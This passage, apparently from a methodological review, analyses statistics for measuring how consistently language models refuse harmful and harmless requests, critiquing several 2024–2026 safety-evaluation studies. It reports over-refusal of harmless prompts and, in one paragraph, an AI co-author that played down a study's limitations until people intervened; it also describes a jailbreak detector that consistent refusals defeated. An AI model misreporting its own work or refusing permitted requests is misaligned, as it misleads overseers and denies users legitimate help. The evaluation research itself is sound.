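Accuracy tests also show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On a three-way classification test called CB, Errica and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.203 for Mixtral, an open model from 2023. Adding one example of each category to the instructions made the model much more consistent, cutting its sensitivity to 0.017, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.672 to 0.652. Errica and colleagues point out that a classifier that always chose the same category would have a sensitivity of about zero.

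They deal with this partly through a companion measure called consistency. It compares the outcome shares of two items that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of outcome c for the two items. For refusals, the items would be two base prompts of the same type. The prompt with 24 refusals and the prompt with 24 full compliances have the same entropy, but their consistency would be only 0.08. Averaging consistency over all pairs of ransomware prompts, for example, would show whether the type is uniformly fragile or whether one odd prompt is responsible. But consistency doesn't measure safety either, since the average would also be a perfect 1 if the model always answered every prompt of the type.

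Not knowing whether a model mostly refuses or mostly answers a prompt is less of a problem when the model refuses nearly everything. Larsen found that, within each of the four small models, prompts with more full compliance tended to be less stable (rank correlations between stability and full compliance ran from −0.47 to −0.70). When a model refuses almost all prompts more than half the time, higher entropy usually means more failures. But higher entropy usually means fewer failures for prompts that the model answers more than half the time, which are the prompts a safety test most needs to find.

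### The consistency confound

An attempt to detect jailbreaks with a related measure, semantic entropy, ran into this problem. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after they are grouped by meaning, so two refusals in different words count as one outcome. Researchers first used it to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a project that tried to detect jailbreaks by their high semantic entropy. The reasoning was that a jailbreak puts a model's safety training in conflict with its training to follow instructions, so repeated runs should produce a mixture of refusals, answers and hedges. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with two collections of prompts, the detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better.

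*The Consistency Confound* attributes 73% to 97% of the detector's misses to consistent refusals. The models refused the harmful prompt in much the same words each time, so the entropy was low and the detector did not flag it. The model behaved safely in most of the missed cases, so it would be wrong to cite this as an example of models consistently giving harmful answers. These cases still counted as misses because the detector was meant to identify harmful prompts regardless of the model's reply.

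The finding supports the narrower point that low entropy is not evidence that a prompt is harmless. The formula also gives low entropy when a model's answers are consistently harmful, though this experiment does not show that. The project's plan listed attackers learning to force consistent harmful answers as a possible weakness, but the abstract reports no test of it.

The percentages also warrant caution. AI systems did at least 95% of the experimental design, coding and writing, for a conference that required AI first authors. Three of the four reviewers, one of them human, rated the paper a borderline accept. The AI system turned to explaining the detector's failure only after the detector had failed, and Trehan and Chopra report that it played down the study's limitations in early drafts until people intervened. The detector was one variant of semantic entropy, and its results varied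 greatly with its settings.

Some detection research uses the word entropy for a different quantity. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) calculates entropy from a model's internal layers, not from the outcomes of repeated runs, and looks at whether it trends up or down. On harmful prompts it trends down in Llama and Qwen 3 and up in Gemma, so a detector has to account for the model. The trend also separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well when the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench, which the paper treats as its hardest comparison. These values can't be compared with RBE, even though both are in principle entropies of a probability distribution.

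### Estimating entropy from a few runs

A tester doesn't know the true outcome probabilities, so they use the observed shares in the formula instead. The resulting entropy estimate is too low on average. Rare outcomes often don't appear in a short test, and when one is missing, the prompt looks more predictable than it is.

A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a true entropy of 0.286 bits. In 25 runs, there is a 28% chance of no failures, which gives an estimate of zero. One failure gives an estimate of 0.242 bits, and two give 0.402. The average estimate over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is 0.253 bits.

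A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds a small amount that depends on the number of runs, N, and on m, the number of different outcomes that occurred:

correction = (m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 25 runs and all three outcomes present, this is 2 / (50 × 0.693) = 0.058 bits. With two outcomes, it is 0.029. The table shows the average results for the prompt that fails 5% of the time:

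| Runs | Simple estimate | With correction | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.286 |
| 25 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

The correction helps, but it doesn't make a very short test reliable. It adds nothing when only one outcome has occurred, so a prompt with 25 refusals still gets zero. The model didn't fail in those runs but might in others, so the failure probability needs its own confidence limit. The correction can also push an estimate above the maximum. For example, nine refusals, eight partial compliances and eight full compliances give 1.64 bits, which is 1.03 when normalised.

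The bias shrinks as the number of runs per prompt grows, so entropies from tests with different numbers of runs can't be compared directly. A model tested five times per prompt will look steadier than an identical one tested 25 times. The tester can correct both entropies, or randomly sample five of the 25 runs for each prompt, as with the flipped-prompt share.

The bias also distorts how the entropy is split into variation between prompts and variation within them. Heverin's pooled entropy rests on more than 1,600 runs, so the bias lowers it by only about 0.001 bits. The per-prompt values rest on 25 runs each, so the bias lowers them much more. Subtracting their mean from the pooled value therefore exaggerates the mutual information. If all of GPT-4o's prompts had had the same chance of flipping, the subtraction would still have given about 0.03 bits on average. The limits worked out above,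 0.085 to 0.191 bits, are well above that, so the prompts did differ in their chance of flipping.

Testers can run this check on their own data by randomly shuffling the outcomes among the prompts, recalculating the mutual information, and repeating about a thousand times. The average of the shuffled results shows how much mutual information would appear by chance.

More runs reveal rare outcomes, but some models allow a more direct method. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2024) notes that a model can give identical answers to two wordings of a prompt even when the probability of that answer differs considerably between them. If one wording has a 99.9% chance of a refusal and another has a 70% chance, a single run of each will usually produce two refusals and an entropy of zero.

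Their index measures how much the log probability of the model's answer to one wording changes when another wording replaces it. It divides this change by the answer's length and averages over all pairs of wordings. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the eight models they tested were all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The index also isn't specific to refusals, so it can rise when a new wording changes how the model phrases its refusal, even if the chance of refusing stays the same.

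### When a simpler share is enough

The Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's runs that fall in its most common outcome, measures nearly the same thing as per-prompt entropy and is easier to explain. Larsen gives the outcomes of 20 runs for three unstable prompts, from which anyone can calculate both measures:

| Request | Refusal | Partial compliance | Full compliance | SSI | Entropy (bits) |
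|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 1.46 |

Both measures rank the prompts in the same order, but that order is a poor guide to safety. The most stable prompt by either measure is the one the model refused least, in only two of 20 runs. The passage request counts as less stable, although the model refused it five times as often. Flip rates counted against refusal, which are 90%, 50% and 85%, show this difference directly.

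With two labels, the SSI and entropy always rank prompts identically because both depend only on the size of the larger share, so entropy adds nothing for a single prompt. With three labels they can disagree, since entropy also depends on how the less common outcomes are divided. A prompt with 11 refusals and nine partial compliances has an SSI of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. One with 12 refusals, four partial compliances and four full compliances appears more stable by its SSI of 0.60 but less stable by its entropy of 1.37 bits.

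Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a measure of sensitivity should treat an even split between two answers as worse than a single stray answer. Both entropy and the SSI, which is the share of the most common answer, meet that requirement. The SSI is 0.5 for an even split and 0.95 for one stray answer in 20. An older measure they mention, the variation ratio, is 1 minus the SSI. Their argument is a good one against counting only distinct answers, but it gives no reason to prefer entropy to the SSI.

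For most refusal tests, the three outcome shares for each base prompt are the most useful results to publish, and the SSI is enough if readers want a single number for consistency. Entropy is worth the extra calculation when the tester wants to split the variation exactly, either into differences between and within prompts or into the effects of wording and sampling. With only two labels, the within-prompt correlation similarly measures differences between prompts. Unlike entropy, it can also be used directly to calculate the design effect, and its value for GPT-4o is about 0.24.

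## Deciding how many runs to make and whether two models differ

A tester who can make 1,625 runs could run each of 65 base prompts 25 times, as Heverin did for GPT-4o, or run 1,625 different prompts once each. The table compares three ways to divide these runs, using the within-prompt correlation of 0.24 and the curve fitted to GPT-4o's results.

| Base prompts | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Prompts expected to flip at least once | Chance of catching one particular prompt that fails 5% of the time |
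|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25 | about 240 | 18 | 72% |
| 325 | 5 | about 830 | about 45 | 23% |
| 1,625 | 1 | 1,625 | 71 | 5% |

Running new prompts improves an estimate of the average failure rate much more than repeating old ones, and it also finds more failing prompts in total. But someone has to write and check every new prompt, and a single run gives almost no information about whether that prompt can fail. Repeats make sense when the list of prompts is fixed and the tester needs to know which of them are unsafe. Finding only a prompt's usual outcome takes fewer runs, as Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B showed.

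### Failures that five runs missed

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failing prompts a short test misses. They used all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety test organised by the risk categories in regulations and policies. They sent each prompt five times to each of two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, at a temperature of 0.2. In a fresh set of runs, they then sent each prompt 150 times, for a total of 854,100 answers per model.

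| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The average hardly changed, because five runs of 5,694 prompts already make a large sample. But the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in Qwen's first five runs, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the longer test, as did 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) for Gemma. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

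The same thing happened in a smaller test of Qwen on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. Without a safety instruction, 5.9% of answers were unsafe after five runs and 6.2% after 25, while the number of failing prompts rose from 36 to 57.

#### Choosing which clean prompts to run again

Running all 4,923 of Qwen's clean prompts another 150 times takes 738,450 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the first five runs could show which prompts to run again. They described each prompt by 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and 35 simple features of its text, such as length and readability. A program that combines many small decision trees then learned from the five-run results which kinds of prompt tended to fail. It scored each prompt without having trained on any prompt with the same intent and without access to the 150-run results.

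When the clean prompts were ranked by this score, 201 of the 493 in Qwen's top tenth had hidden failures. This rate of 40.8% is 2.54 times what a random choice would be expected to give (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 had hidden failures, which is 1.87 times the random rate (1.34 to 2.36). Ranking reduced the number of runs needed to find each hidden failure from about 935 to 370 for Qwen, and from about 3,900 to 2,100 for Gemma.

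A much simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked prompts by how similar in meaning they were to the five closest prompts that had already failed, and found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Gemma. Ranking by length did worse than random choice for Qwen but better for Gemma. A small team could therefore start with prompts similar to known failures, without training anything.

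The ranking only helps a tester decide which prompts to test first. A low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe, since three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and over four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. The failure rate among the chosen prompts also can't be used as the model's overall rate, because the tester chose them for being likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that they can't show they chose the reported set of features before seeing the 150-run results, so the 2.54 may be slightly too favorable.

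#### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged the answers. One of the researchers labelled 200 of them without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on 80.0%, with a kappa of 0.598. The model had marked 90 of the 200 as failures, and the researcher disagreed with 17 of those labels. The researcher also marked 23 answers as failures that the model had passed.

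Because a single wrong label can mark a prompt as failing, some of the hidden failures may not be real. If a judge wrongly failed one safe answer in a thousand, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. The judge must have made fewer errors than that on Gemma's answers, since Gemma's figure was only 3.8%, but it could have made that many on Qwen's, where the figure was 16.0%. Kadadekar read candidate flips by hand and found that most were scoring errors, so a person should read the failing answers of any prompt that failed only once or twice.

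### Does a short test underestimate the failure rate?

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) introduced Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, a method modelled on the stress testing of electronics. The tester sends each prompt many times under controlled conditions, such as different temperatures, and estimates the chance of failure per run. Broadwater compared three runs per prompt with up to 100 on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n, and concluded that "shallow evaluation systematically underestimates operational risk".

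This can't be literally true, because if a prompt has a failure probability p, the expected share of failures is p after one run, three runs or 100 runs. Extra runs narrow the spread of the estimates but don't change their mean, and the AIRBench averages behaved this way.

A short test undercounts the prompts that can fail, and it usually underestimates the failure probability of a single fragile prompt. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will show no failures in 94% of three-run tests, and in the other 6% it will appear to fail at least a third of the time. The many low estimates and the few very high ones cancel out when averaged over a large set of prompts.

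In the paper's main comparison, the average failure rate was already 14.4% with three runs per prompt, although the paper describes the estimated failure probability as rising from near zero as runs accumulate. Three of the models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of runs, and the fourth failed in 31.9%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a fuller version, words the claim more carefully and notes that the averages are above zero from the first run. Its main example is two models that score similarly in a short test. With three runs per prompt, Gemma 3n scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt on the same 90 prompts at the same temperature, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%.

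These are different measures. The short test used a graded score, with 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for an answer that doesn't clearly refuse, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Applying that scale to the labels from the 100-run test puts both on the same footing:

| | Gemma 3n | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80.5% | 92.2% |
| No clear refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Incoherent | 0% | 6.1% |
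| Graded score from these labels | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| Reported score with three runs | 0.978 | 0.989 |

Three runs of the same prompts should have produced scores close to 0.876 and 0.924, typically within about 0.02. The reported scores are further off than chance or the number of runs can explain, so something else must have changed between the two stages, perhaps the grading.

The comparison between two models also depends heavily on which labels count as failures. Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted, 11.4 times as often when unclear refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent answers were also added. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent answers, which are a defect but don't help an attacker.

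Gemma's 19.5% is also about 30 times its 0.63% in the hidden-failure study, although GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. The prompt selection and temperature differed, and other settings may have too. In the hidden-failure study, going from five runs to 150 changed each model's average by less than 0.1 percentage points. A tester who doubts an average should check the prompts, instructions and grading before doing more runs.

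### How much zero flips can rule out

A prompt that never flips in a test may still have a failure probability above zero. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of no flips in N independent runs, (1 − p)^N, falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 25 runs, the exact limit is 11.3%, and the quick rule gives 12%. If a prompt's true failure rate were 11.3%, one in twenty 25-run tests would find no failures.

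| Runs without a flip | Upper limit on the failure probability | 3/N | Entropy at that limit (bits, two outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.08 |

The third row applies to more than two-thirds of Heverin's base prompts. Their measured entropy is zero, but 25 refusals are compatible with a true entropy of about 0.51 bits, or 0.62 if the unobserved failures were split evenly between partial and full compliance. Both are well above the pooled values of 0.293 and 0.346 bits that Heverin uses to compare the models. Because Heverin's 25 runs used different rewordings, the limit applies to the average failure probability over rewordings of that kind, not to any one wording.

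Testers can also use the table to decide how many runs to make. A tester needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of catching a prompt that fails 3% of the time, and about 300 for one that fails 1% of the time. Simple repetition is impractical for catching failures much rarer than that.

The limit is a worst case, and most clean prompts have failure probabilities far below it. After five clean runs, a prompt's failure probability could still be as high as 45%, yet 84% of the prompts that passed Qwen's first five runs also passed the next 150. For a GPT-4o prompt with no flips in 25 runs, the fitted curve implies an average failure probability of about 0.5%. That estimate uses data from other prompts and depends on the shape of the curve, whereas the 11.3% limit depends only on the prompt's own runs.

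Testers shouldn't pool only the prompts that never flipped to get a tighter upper limit on the flip rate. GPT-4o had 47 such prompts, with 1,175 refusals in total, and the 3/N rule would give a limit of 0.26%. That limit would be misleading because the prompts were chosen because they didn't flip, so a model that often flips on other prompts could also get a low limit.

### Is GPT-4o's refusal boundary tighter than GPT-4.1's?

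Heverin concludes that GPT-4o enforces refusals more tightly than GPT-4.1, based on its lower entropy and fewer partial compliances. The paper's statistical tests compare perturbation families and request types within each model, but none compares the two models. The published counts are enough for a rough check.

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. For the difference between two flip rates, p₁ from n₁ runs and p₂ from n₂ runs, it is:

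standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

GPT-4o flipped in 71 of 1,625 runs and GPT-4.1 in 87 of 1,649, a difference of 0.91 percentage points. The standard error is 0.75 points, so the difference is about 1.2 standard errors. By convention, researchers treat a difference as statistically significant when it is at least about two. The same check on the paper's other comparisons gives:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Difference in standard errors |
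|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 4.37% | 5.28% | 1.2 |
| Partial compliance | 0.98% | 1.70% | 1.8 |
| Full compliance | 3.38% | 3.58% | 0.3 |
| Pooled entropy (bits) | 0.293 | 0.346 | 1.4 |
| Flipped-prompt share | 27.7% | 31.8% | 0.5 |

None of the differences reaches two standard errors, and the first four rows overstate the evidence for a difference because they are calculated as if every run were independent. With the design effects of about 7 estimated for these data, the standard error of the difference in flip rates grows to about 2.0 points, so the difference is only about 0.5 standard errors. The last row, which counts each prompt as a single observation, leads to the same conclusion. Partial compliance comes closest to a real difference, but the largest of five comparisons may be large by chance, and this one is based on 44 answers.

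GPT-4o may still be more consistent, since all five differences point the same way. But they all come from the same runs, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence. The data fit no difference, or a modest one in the other direction, about as well as they fit GPT-4o being more consistent.

An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.91 points would take about 2,400 base prompts per model at 25 runs each. With one run per prompt, it would take about 8,700 prompts per model but only a seventh as many total runs. These figures assume that each model gets its own set of prompts, which is the least efficient way to compare two models.

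### Comparing models on the same prompts

Some requests are hard for every model, and that variation swamps a small difference between two of them. A paired comparison removes much of it. The tester sends the same prompts and rewordings to both models, subtracts one flip rate from the other for each base prompt, and then works with the differences. In this invented example, each model gets 20 runs of each base prompt:

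| Base prompt | Model C | Model D | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 |

If the six prompts for each model were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, because the flip rates run from 0% to 70%. The differences run only from 0 to 10 points, and their standard error is 2.0:

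standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of base prompts)

The same 5.8-point difference is 0.4 standard errors in the unpaired comparison and 2.9 in the paired one. Six prompts are too few for a real test, but pairing gives a similar gain with more prompts when the same requests are difficult for both models. If Heverin's sets of 65 and 66 prompts mostly overlap, a paired analysis of the raw data could be considerably more precise than the comparison above, which gave a difference of 0.5 standard errors. McNemar's test makes the same kind of paired comparison when each model gets only one run per prompt.

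Flip rates are often zero for most prompts and high for a few, so a formula based on the standard deviation can be unreliable. Resampling by prompt, a form of the method known as the bootstrap, makes fewer assumptions. From a test with 200 base prompts, for example, the tester:

1. draws 200 prompts at random from the list, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all;
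2. takes all of both models' runs for each prompt drawn, and calculates the difference in flip rate;
3. repeats this a few thousand times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If it includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better. Drawing whole prompts rather than individual runs keeps each prompt's runs together, so the interval accounts for their similarity without a separate estimate of their correlation. Drawing the same prompts for both models preserves the pairing. Broadwater used a paired bootstrap over prompts to compare temperatures. The method works equally well for entropy, the share of flipped prompts, or the difference between reworded and unchanged runs.

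The bootstrap has to resample units that vary independently. Broadwater and Broadwater's intervals come from 2,000 resamples of prompts, but their 5,694 prompts fall into only 314 groups by category and intent. As they acknowledge, the intervals don't allow for similarity within those groups, so they may be too narrow. If a tester counts ten variants of one request as ten base prompts, the bootstrap should draw all ten together. The bootstrap also can't make up for a short list of prompts. If only three prompts in a test ever flip, the interval mostly reflects how often those three are drawn.

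### When the settings decide which model looks safer

Even a precise comparison holds only for the settings used. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested how often changing the settings alone could reverse a ranking. They ran three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on five tests, with one fixed selection of about 300 items from each. They varied the instruction template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the way of scoring the answer. This gave 48 combinations on four of the tests and 12 on the fifth.

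For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the combinations in which each one came out ahead and reported the smaller count as a share of all combinations:

reversal share = min(N₊, N₋) / (all combinations)

Here N₊ is the number of combinations in which the first model scored higher and N₋ the number in which it scored lower. The share is at most 0.5, when the combinations split evenly. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the highest share for any pair of models was 0.479, so 23 of the 48 combinations contradicted the majority. On XSTest, which mainly checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, the highest share was 0.292, or 14 combinations. The combinations on XSTest produced all six possible rankings of the three models. Five rankings remained after dropping the step-by-step template and the highest temperature, which are less standard choices for these tests.

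The measure counts a reversal however small the gap between two models, so nearly equal models will swap places by chance alone. With 295 items and a score around 80%, chance moves a single score by two or three points. Li and colleagues checked four TruthfulQA combinations on three random subsets of the items, and the rankings held apart from one tie, which is some evidence that not all the reversals are noise. Some settings may also have made the test invalid, since all three models had the same lowest score on XSTest, 50.5%, which looks like the result of giving the same answer to every item.

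None of the five tests is mainly about refusing harmful requests, although XSTest includes some for contrast with its harmless ones. The models are also small, old and compressed to fit a consumer graphics card, so the shares are weak evidence of how often rankings of frontier models would reverse. With models of any size, though, a developer who can choose the template, temperature and scoring after seeing the results can choose the ones that favour its own model.

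Making more runs doesn't protect against this, because it only measures the effect of a particular setting more precisely. Testers should fix the settings before the first run and use those of the product they want to judge. Testers who claim that one model is safer than another in general should repeat the paired comparison under several plausible settings and publish the difference and its interval for each.

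## Measuring inconsistent refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every prompt would win or tie every comparison described so far. On harmful requests, its flip rate, flipped-prompt share and entropy would all be zero, because every run would end in a refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that 60% of its core set of agent tests measure only unsafe behaviour, so their scores also can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

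The remedy is to run the same measures on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The reference outcome is then an answer, and a false refusal counts as a flip. The resemblance matters because models refuse ordinary questions less often. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of add-on defences, consistently found more false refusals on XSTest, whose harmless requests contain sensitive wording, than on prompts from the Open Assistant collection. *OR-Bench* (2024) is larger, with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, including 1,000 hard ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts to check that a model still refuses when it should.

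### What the harmless side adds

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at three stages of its training. At each stage they sent it 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 96%, and refusals of harmless ones fell from 45% to 16%. A test with only harmful requests would have scored the finished model slightly worse than the first-stage version.

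Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. It rose from 55 to 80 percentage points. The gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that answers everything, so a report needs to include both rates as well as the gap.

Newer and larger models show the same trade-off. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated fresh harmful and harmless prompts and ran both sets on the same models. These are some of the results:

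| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0% |

Among the 14 models in Deniz and colleagues' main tables, those that were safer on harmful prompts tended to be less willing to answer harmless ones (rank correlation −0.78). Claude 3.5 and Qwen 3.5 were almost equally safe, but Claude 3.5 refused twice as many harmless prompts. Claude 4.5 was far safer than GPT-4o and also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, so the trade-off isn't fixed. The researchers deliberately selected difficult prompts on which models disagreed, so the rates don't estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. The models' developers have since released newer ones.

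Partial compliance is harder to interpret on this side. An answer that declines a harmless request but gives some of the content may be unhelpful, or it may reasonably answer the harmless reading of an ambiguous question. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which proposes a method of safety training, reports the three outcomes separately for the hard OR-Bench prompts. The last column is calculated from its shares:

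| Version of the model | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal | Pooled entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% | 0.97 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% | 1.04 |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% | 1.29 |

The new method has the highest entropy, although it refuses outright much less often than ordinary fine-tuning. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts partial compliance as refusal, which gives the two trained versions almost equal refusal rates of 39.8% and 40.9%. Testers therefore need to publish all three shares here too.

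### The Semantic Confusion study

A refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't show whether a model refuses a whole subject or only certain phrasings. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference. They call contradictory decisions on prompts with the same intent "semantic confusion", such as when a model answers a question but refuses a close paraphrase.

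They built a collection called ParaGuard from 2,000 seed prompts, drawn at random from OR-Bench and two similar collections, USEBench and PHTest. For each seed they generated five paraphrases by changing words, shifting the level of formality, or making keywords softer or harsher. Each paraphrase had to pass three filters:

- Its similarity to the seed, as scored by a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, had to be at least 0.60.
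- Its overlap with the seed, compared character by character, could be no more than 0.90, which removed near-copies.
- A combined risk score from several safety models had to be low enough for the prompt to count as harmless.

Anonto and colleagues sent the prompts to Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT models at temperature 0. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "cannot" or "not allowed". This rule can misclassify helpful answers to harmless prompts, such as a warning that two cleaning products cannot be mixed. When a model refuses only one prompt in twenty, a few such errors can make up much of the result.

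#### How the three measures work

For each refused prompt r, the method finds the five accepted prompts most similar to it. It then scores the difference between r and each accepted prompt a, using three signals from the model under test:

- Token drift is the average difference in meaning between matched tokens, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of them.
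- Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the two prompts.
- Perplexity contrast is the difference between the prompts' perplexities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model.

With the weights that Anonto and colleagues chose, the score for a pair is:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

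The refused prompt's own index is the average over its five neighbours:

CI(r) = [CS(a₁, r) + … + CS(a₅, r)] / 5

Three figures then summarise CI(r) across a model's refused prompts. The Confusion Index is its mean, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts for which it is at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is its standard deviation.

#### The main contrast

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
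| Harmless prompts refused | about 4.7% | about 4.7% |
| Confusion Index | 0.737 | 0.670 |
| Confusion Rate | 40.9% | 0.4% |

Mistral and Qwen each refused about 500 prompts. The Confusion Rate classes about 200 of Mistral's refusals as severely confused, against about two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that one model can refuse as often as another while being much more consistent about what it refuses. This is possible, but the Confusion Rate is weak evidence for it.

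### What the Confusion Rate measures

The hundredfold gap depends on the cutoff of 0.75. Mistral's mean is just below it and Qwen's is further below, so a modest difference in means puts many of Mistral's refusals above the cutoff and almost none of Qwen's. A rough calculation for other cutoffs assumes that each model's scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for Mistral, in line with the paper, and 0.030 for Qwen, chosen to reproduce its rate of 0.4%.

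| Cutoff | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 0.4% | about 90 |
| 0.70 | 83% | 16% | about 5 |
| 0.65 | 99% | 75% | 1.3 |

The Llama 2 results also depend on the cutoff. The two models had a Confusion Index of about 0.75 and Confusion Rates of 48% to 50%. Any model whose scores are spread evenly around the cutoff will have a rate near 50%.

Anonto and colleagues tried many combinations of the cutoff and the three weights (a grid search) and chose one for its interpretability and coverage. Those reasons don't establish that the score matches what a person would call a contradiction. Different weights could change both the means and the gap.

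The two means are still about two standard deviations apart, so the scores do differ between the models. But it isn't clear that this gap reflects contradictory refusals. All three signals raise the score as the two prompts in a pair become less similar. A pair of almost identical prompts therefore scores close to zero, even when the model refuses one and accepts the other, which is the clearest kind of contradiction.

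The method also sets no limit on how distant a neighbour can be. The paper's definition of confusion requires the two prompts to be more similar than some threshold, but the published procedure takes the five nearest accepted prompts from any seed. If a model refuses every paraphrase of a question, the procedure compares each refusal with accepted prompts about something else, so the score may be high even though the model was consistent.

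In practice, the score depends on more than distance. For Mistral 7B, it rose slightly as refused prompts became more similar to their accepted neighbours, with a great deal of scatter. Anonto and colleagues take the scatter as evidence that the score adds information that sentence similarity lacks. It may, but that information describes the text of the prompts, not the model's probability of refusing. The score also uses each model's own token representations and perplexities, so part of the gap between Mistral and Qwen could come from differences in how the two models represent text. The paper does not explain how the researchers obtained these signals for the closed GPT models.

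The breakdown by type of paraphrase has a different weakness. Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's refusals were most confused for low-risk paraphrases and least confused for risky-looking ones. The published percentages correspond to very few refusals:

| Paraphrases | Refused | Severely confused |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the seed in meaning and wording, low risk | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Similar in wording, with drift in meaning | 14 | 9 (64%) |
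| Close in meaning, new wording, high risk | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Close in meaning, new wording, low risk | 11 | 3 (27%) |

The last two rows differ in risk but have the same Confusion Rate, which doesn't fit the claim that confusion is highest at low risk. The rate is highest in the group whose meaning had drifted, where a different decision is easiest to justify.

### A flip rate within each group of paraphrases

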